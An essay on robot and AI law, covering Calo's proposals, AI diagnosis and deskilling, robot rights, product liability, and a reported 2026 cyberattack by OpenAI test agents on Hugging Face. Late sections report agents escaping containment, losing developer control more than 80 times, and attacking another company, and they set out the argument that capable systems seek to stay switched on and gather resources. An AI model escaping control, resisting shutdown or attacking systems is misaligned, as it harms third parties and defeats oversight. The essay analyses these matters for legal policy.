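Malpractice law holds doctors to the standard of care of a competent professional. Once a machine-learning system diagnoses a disease demonstrably better than doctors do, a doctor who doesn't use it will start to look negligent. At first the doctor and the system may do better together than either alone, because they make different kinds of mistakes. As the system improves, the doctor adds less. A doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong will find the decision hard to defend in court, so the safest course is to accept its answer. Hospitals will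 then have little reason to pay for human diagnosticians, and those who remain will get less practice.

The damage to diagnosis comes later. Diagnostic systems learn from records of past cases diagnosed by human doctors. If most new records contain the machine's own diagnoses, they provide little independent evidence about whether it is right. The system could keep repeating a mistake, and few doctors would have the skill to notice.

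Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau propose changing the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a doctor. This may make diagnoses less accurate. Suppose a doctor overrules the diagnostic system in ten cases out of a hundred. Patients benefit only if she is right more often than the system in those ten cases, which is unlikely once the system is clearly better. Patients today would then suffer some wrong diagnoses so that later patients could have a more reliable system. The rule might also create another moral crumple zone, a doctor who signs off on diagnoses she can no longer assess and takes the blame for the wrong ones.

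There is now some evidence from colonoscopy that using AI can deskill doctors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI detection tool at the end of 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

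A drop of six percentage points is large, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But a comparison of two periods cannot show that AI caused it. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first, so tired or hurried doctors may explain part of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so perhaps the doctors had instead become less attentive after getting used to a tool that pointed out growths.

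Either explanation would support one step of the argument, that doctors who get used to AI do worse without it. It would also make the problem harder to solve. Having doctors do some cases unaided would be an easy alternative to involving one in every diagnosis and would produce independent records, but it might not keep them in practice. The Polish doctors were already doing almost half of their examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. The study did not test the other steps, such as whether malpractice law would force doctors to rely on the machine or whether the machine's training data would get worse.

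### The android fallacy and the case for protecting robots

Courts could also misplace responsibility by treating the machine as a person, a mistake Richards and Smart call the android fallacy. They imagine two versions of a driverless car, one with its control system hidden inside and one controlled by a humanoid robot in the driver's seat. The two cars do the same job, so Richards and Smart think the law should treat them the same way. But people would be tempted to think that the humanoid robot had made a choice. Herbert Burkert, who reviewed an early version of the paper for Jotwell, pointed out that the more free will people see in a robot, the less responsibility they assign to its designers.

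This advice is good for deciding who pays after an accident, but less helpful for understanding how robots affect the people around them. A passenger might trust the chauffeur, confide in it or feel sorry for it, and would probably do none of this with a hidden computer. A robot's shape can therefore matter even if its software is the same.

Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, starts from such reactions, which Calo calls social valence. In her chapter in the first *Robot Law*, she suggests that the law might one day protect social robots from abuse, much as it protects some animals. By social robots she means physical, autonomous machines that interact with people emotionally. She doesn't claim that they can suffer. She argues that laws against cruelty to animals also depend on how people feel about particular animals, and that cruelty may harden the person who commits it. A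 child who learns to kick a lifelike robot might go on to kick a dog or another child. Kant made the same argument about cruelty to animals.

People do become attached to such machines. In a 2013 workshop, Darling and a colleague gave participants toy robot dinosaurs to play with, then asked them to destroy the toys. The participants refused, and one took a hatchet to a dinosaur only after the organisers threatened to destroy all the toys. The workshop doesn't show, however, that hitting a robot makes anyone crueller, which legislators would have to assume to justify a law against it. They would also have to decide which robots are lifelike enough to protect, and why owners should not be free to break their own property.

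Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, and Jelle van Dijk, a design researcher, argue in the opening chapter of the second *Robot Law* that robots are artefacts through which people act in the world, so they are not the kind of thing that could have rights. They think the debate about robot rights distracts from biased systems, exploited workers and lost privacy, which mostly hurt people with little power. They also think it helps the people who design and sell robots avoid responsibility for them, which is Richards and Smart's main worry too.

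Birhane and van Dijk's objection works best against people who want rights for the sake of the robots. Darling wants to protect robots for the sake of humans, who are also Birhane and van Dijk's priority. They disagree about which human problems deserve attention first, and Birhane and van Dijk have the better case. Biased systems and exploited workers are documented problems, while the idea that abusing robots makes people cruel is still mostly conjecture. If attachment turns out to cause harm, lawmakers could begin with companies that exploit it to sell things, before they punish people for kicking robots.

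### How judges imagine robots

Judges had been comparing people and robots for decades before these scholars warned about metaphors. *Robots in American Law* (Calo, 2016) reviews half a century of cases, most of which legal scholars had never discussed. In several cases about import tariffs, courts had to decide whether a toy robot represented something animate. Maryland taxed food sold where there was a performance, so in 1987 a court there had to decide whether the singing mechanical animals at Chuck E. Cheese, a chain of children's restaurants, counted as one. It held that a pre-programmed robot cannot perform music because it has no skill and leaves no room for "spontaneous human flaw".

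In a third case, from 1989, a salvage company wanted exclusive rights to the wreck of the *S.S. Central America*, which lay nearly a mile and a half down. Salvagers normally had to send divers to take possession of a wreck, but this company had sent a remote-controlled robot. The court accepted this and created a test for possession at a distance. Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016) lists its four parts. The salvager must locate the wreck, get live images of it, have a robot nearby that can handle objects, and intend to control the site.

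Judges also use the word "robot" in cases that involve no robots. In *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, Calo (2016) searched for the word in headnotes, which are lawyers' short summaries of court decisions. He found that judges nearly always used it to mean a person without discretion. In 1974 a union wanted a black judge, Leon Higginbotham, to withdraw from a race discrimination case because he had spoken to a group of black historians. Higginbotham asked in reply whether black judges should be robots, cut off from their own heritage. Other courts have disbelieved witnesses who sounded robotic. Many of these witnesses were immigrants who may have been testifying in a second language, so Calo worries that the metaphor hides prejudice.

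A robot in this sense is also someone who cannot be at fault. In *Frye v. Baskin*, a 1950 Missouri case, a boy let a girl who could not drive take the wheel of his father's Jeep and told her where to turn. He changed his mind in the middle of an instruction, and she crashed. The court said she had controlled the car as if she were a robot, so any negligence was his. This is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because the blame moved from the person at the wheel to the person giving the orders. Vasquez could not have used the same defence, because her job was to watch for the machine's mistakes, but her lawyer made a similar point about Uber.

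Calo thinks this picture of the robot is increasingly out of date, because newer machines can surprise the people who made them. He expects that courts may keep relying on it by always looking for a human to blame. In one plane crash case, the court held the airline liable for loading the plane badly, although Calo considers the autopilot the more obvious cause. His evidence is limited because headnotes are an imperfect guide to what judges think and, as he concedes, a judge may talk about robots in one way and decide cases about real ones in another. The shipwreck case suggests that some judges can adapt well.

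The judges' view also has the advantage of protecting them from the android fallacy, since they already regard robots as tools, as Richards and Smart recommend. But they need to recognize that a tool can behave in ways nobody planned without having a will of its own.

### Copy or vote

A conscious machine would be a much harder problem, which Calo illustrates with what he calls the "Copy or Vote" paradox. American law lets people have children and gives each adult citizen a vote. An AI with both rights might make ten million copies of itself every second, he told The Boston Globe (2017), and it is unclear whether all of them should be able to vote. If they could, they would soon outnumber human voters. To prevent this, the law would have to take away one of the rights, and Calo asked which one in an interview excerpted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015). He adds that the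 Constitution requires a president to be at least 35, which makes little sense for a machine that has an adult mind from the start.

Legislators could compromise by limiting copying or giving all copies of the same machine a single vote, but the machine would then have fewer rights than a human. The paradox therefore shows only that lawmakers could not simply extend human rights to machines, not that machines could never have rights. Calo attributes the problem to the Constitution's assumption that people are born, grow old and die.

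He otherwise leaves conscious machines out of his work. Today's robots have no intentions, but they can already injure people, and people can become attached to them. Courts have to deal with those cases now, whether or not anyone ever builds a conscious machine.

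## What does robot law offer the governance of AI?

Much of what Calo wrote between 2014 and 2017 was advice to lawmakers, and governments and courts have since done enough about AI to test that advice. He saw several problems early, but his influence appears mainly in legal scholarship, and there is little sign that policymakers were acting on his advice.

### The case for a Federal Robotics Commission

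Calo proposed a new federal agency in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, which Brookings published in 2014. He began with Toyota, whose customers had alleged that their cars accelerated on their own. Some experts suspected the software, and Congress told the Department of Transportation to look for an electronic cause. The department's road safety agency lacked the expertise, so it asked NASA, which reported in February 2011 that it had found none. Calo thought the government could not keep relying on NASA engineers to investigate car malfunctions.

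He argued that regulators who don't understand a technology can act too slowly or too quickly. The Federal Communications Commission had spent ten years studying cognitive radios, which choose their own frequency and power. Such radios could use idle emergency channels, but a faulty or hacked one might drown out an ambulance crew. The Food and Drug Administration may have approved robotic surgery too quickly because it saw it as a form of keyhole surgery. Agencies also failed to learn from each other, so discussions of driverless cars rarely mentioned drones.

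Calo's precedents were agencies formed around a technology, such as the Federal Radio Commission of the 1920s, which later became the Federal Communications Commission. The commission he proposed would be small, with engineers and lawyers working together. It would fund basic research, advise other agencies and legislators, and file briefs in court cases that depended on complicated software. It would not make rules, at least at first. He considered general enforcement "highly undesirable" at that early stage, but he wanted the core of an agency that could regulate later if robots became as important as cars.

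The Toyota case is more complicated than Calo suggested. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert testified about faults in the code. An official body of experts can therefore miss things or leave a question open, although the case also supports Calo's view that somebody has to be able to read the code.

The radio precedent has a different weakness, which is that the Radio Commission issued broadcasting licences from the start. That makes it a good precedent for a separate agency but a poor one for an advisory agency. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* doubted that Calo's good intentions about keeping the agency advisory would last, citing bureaucratic precedent.

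Calo conceded that existing bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), could hold the expertise. He thought this would make less sense as robots spread, and that a standards body would be an odd adviser to courts and Congress. The novelist Cory Doctorow's objection was more basic and close to Balkin's. He could not think of a legal principle that would suit robots but not computers. Calo answered that robots act on the world physically, and that even if they are just powerful computers, few people in government understand them. I find the second answer much stronger, and it applies equally well to AI without a body.

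### What the United States did instead

The United States has never created the commission. In 2023 it set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The institute resembles the alternative Calo had considered second best.

In October 2026 President Trump added a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. "Super intelligence" is his name for AI in general. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The task force is meant to get agencies to talk to each other, as Calo wanted, but its members are officials with other jobs rather than the permanent staff of specialists he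 had in mind.

The main policy for the most advanced models is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. They signed on 29 September 2026 and agreed the first deadlines with the task force in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates:

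- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

The auditors have no deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Calo had warned about this kind of arrangement in his 2017 primer on AI policy for lawmakers. He wrote that the few companies dominating AI would prefer ethical standards to binding rules, because they face no penalty for dropping a standard when it becomes inconvenient.

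Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports two remarks that bear on the argument from expertise. Trump said the models are so complex that it would be very hard for outsiders to get into them. Calo had started from the same difficulty and concluded that the government should hire people who can do it. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that advances in the technology had made an earlier House task force report on AI obsolete. That is a good argument for a permanent staff, who could update their advice as the technology changes.

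Still, an advisory commission would not have fixed the accord's main weakness. Its experts could have told the government whether an audit was any good, but could not have made a company accept one or act on the result. Calo's opposition to enforcement made sense for the small robotics industry of 2014, but is much less convincing for companies whose systems can already attack other people's computers.

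### Is software a product?

A company is strictly liable only for a defective product, and American courts have usually taken "product" to mean something tangible. Calo noted in the Brookings paper that courts had limited what insurers must pay for software glitches because they reasoned that information is not a tangible good. If code is not a product, the person it injures normally has to prove that someone was careless.

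Courts drew the line there because they did not want to treat ideas as products. In a 1991 case, two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick and eat mushrooms that were poisonous. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, but suggested that software might be different. For most robots, the question of whether code is a product rarely arises, because the code comes inside a machine that plainly is one. It matters when someone sells the code separately, as with the drone apps Calo mentions, or when there is no machine at all.

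The European Union has answered it by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product wherever it runs. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner did not use for work. In Calo's example of Word destroying a manuscript, a claim could therefore succeed in Europe if the writer were an amateur.

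This supports Balkin's point that robots stood out partly because American law limits liability for other software. Europe has now taken a different approach to software liability, so robots stand out less there.

The directive also deals with emergence. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after its sale. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, they can presume one that the claimant has shown to be likely. But in countries that keep this defence, a manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Some people harmed by behaviour that no one could have foreseen may therefore go without compensation.

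In the United States, the leading ruling came from a trial court in Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot that played a fictional character, died by suicide in 2024. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

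The court decided only that the case could proceed. Its ruling does not bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review it. The distinction it draws may also be hard to apply, because designers build chatbots to produce conversation.

*Garcia* partly supports and partly challenges the theory of robot law. The alleged harm was a death, the kind of harm Calo associated with embodiment, but the software had no body. It worked through a boy's feelings for the character, an example of social valence. Calo had expected such feelings to cause legal trouble when people got hurt rescuing machines, but the more serious cases have involved attachment to software that communicates by voice or text.

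A company can also choose how human its chatbot seems. Once a court considers whether that choice was a design defect, the manufacturer may have to answer for the chatbot's social valence. Applying the idea to product liability is more practical than using it to justify a law against kicking robots.

### Negligence and AI agents

Calo also warned of "victims without perpetrators" in his Brookings paper. His examples of unforeseen behaviour included a program by the artist Darius Kazemi that bought random items on Amazon. If it ordered something illegal, many criminal statutes would not apply to Kazemi, because they require intent.

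In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out a cyberattack on another company, Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI in November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that the machines went rogue. He focuses on what people at the company decided. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, removed safeguards for the tests, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had got out. He also alleges that its public safety assurances were misleading.

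The theory avoids Calo's problem because it doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to have predicted which company the agents would attack, or how. It only requires that they could have predicted that badly contained hacking systems might attack someone. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* takes the same approach.

OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it does not help OpenAI much here, because a problem that every lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. Bonta also uses OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that the problem was foreseeable. However, companies might publish less about dangers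 if every warning can later be used against them.

The case may not settle what foreseeability means in tort law, because California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for negligence. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he challenges. These remedies are closer to the risk management Calo recommended in 2015 than to an ordinary claim for compensation.

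A separate class action raises the problem of intent more directly. Duball reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers rely on California's computer crime statute and argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. The statute mostly concerns people who "knowingly" enter a system without permission, so the court may have to decide whose knowledge counts, a problem Kazemi's shopping program raised on a much smaller scale.

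Legal scholars disagree about how much the law has to change to deal with AI. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, cites Calo's 2015 article to support the doubt that frameworks built around human agency can cope with harm by AI, which is direct evidence of the school's influence on scholarship. An article in Lawfare argues instead that AI agents may resemble traditional products more than people assume and that existing doctrines need only targeted adjustments. Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence with some qualifications, and points out that tort law will largely govern the development of advanced models while regulation before release is weak.

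Calo now works on negligence by AI agents, and he wrote the 2026 Berlin paper with Paternolli. His support for negligence liability depends partly on workable standards of care, which the White House accord could help to supply. Once companies have written down minimum standards for their controls, a court can ask whether a company met its own. California already alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. A voluntary promise may therefore gain some legal force after an accident, though companies that foresee this will have a reason to promise little.

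### Present harms and extreme risks

In 2015 Calo doubted that AI would soon approach human intelligence, a view that now looks mistaken. By late 2026 AI agents can find unknown weaknesses in computer networks and exploit them without human direction, which used to require skilled specialists. This matters more for his priorities than for his legal argument.

The 2017 primer deals mostly with issues such as unfair decisions by algorithms, the use of force, safety standards, privacy and lost jobs. Calo also discussed the claim that AI threatens human existence. He did not rule it out, but he saw no path to such a threat from the machine learning of the time. He worried that too much attention to it would distract policymakers from harms already happening and draw money away from research on them. He quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thought the real problem was that computers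 are too stupid and have already taken over the world.

He was blunter in May 2023, when leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Calo suggested on social media that companies had two motives for such warnings. A far-fetched danger would not require them to change their business much, while protecting workers, privacy or the environment would be expensive. The warnings also let them advertise how powerful their products were. He thought that if AI threatened humanity, it would do so by worsening inequality, degrading information and using up natural resources.

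People who put extreme risks first start from the fact that some mistakes cannot be corrected. Courts can compensate the victims of a biased hiring program and order the company to fix it. They could do neither if humans permanently lost control of AI, so prevention has to begin before the evidence is complete. Staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system pursuing a badly chosen goal has reason to do both, even if it isn't conscious and hates no one. The pace of development makes prevention more urgent. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

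The events of 2026 make this case stronger than it was when Calo wrote the primer in 2017. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents show that a developer can lose control of systems it is watching, which was mostly a thought experiment when the primer appeared. They do not show that a catastrophe is likely, since none of them caused one.

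Calo's suspicion of the companies has proved only partly right. Some of their leaders have called for slower development of the most advanced models, which would cost the companies far more than a vague warning about extinction. But the accord they signed has no penalties, much as he would have predicted.

His point about limited attention still holds when the two concerns compete, as when a legislature has time for only one bill and must choose between biased software and catastrophic risk. They compete less over AI agents. Better containment, outside inspection and liability for careless testing would protect the next company that an agent might attack, and are also among the measures that people worried about losing control of AI most want.
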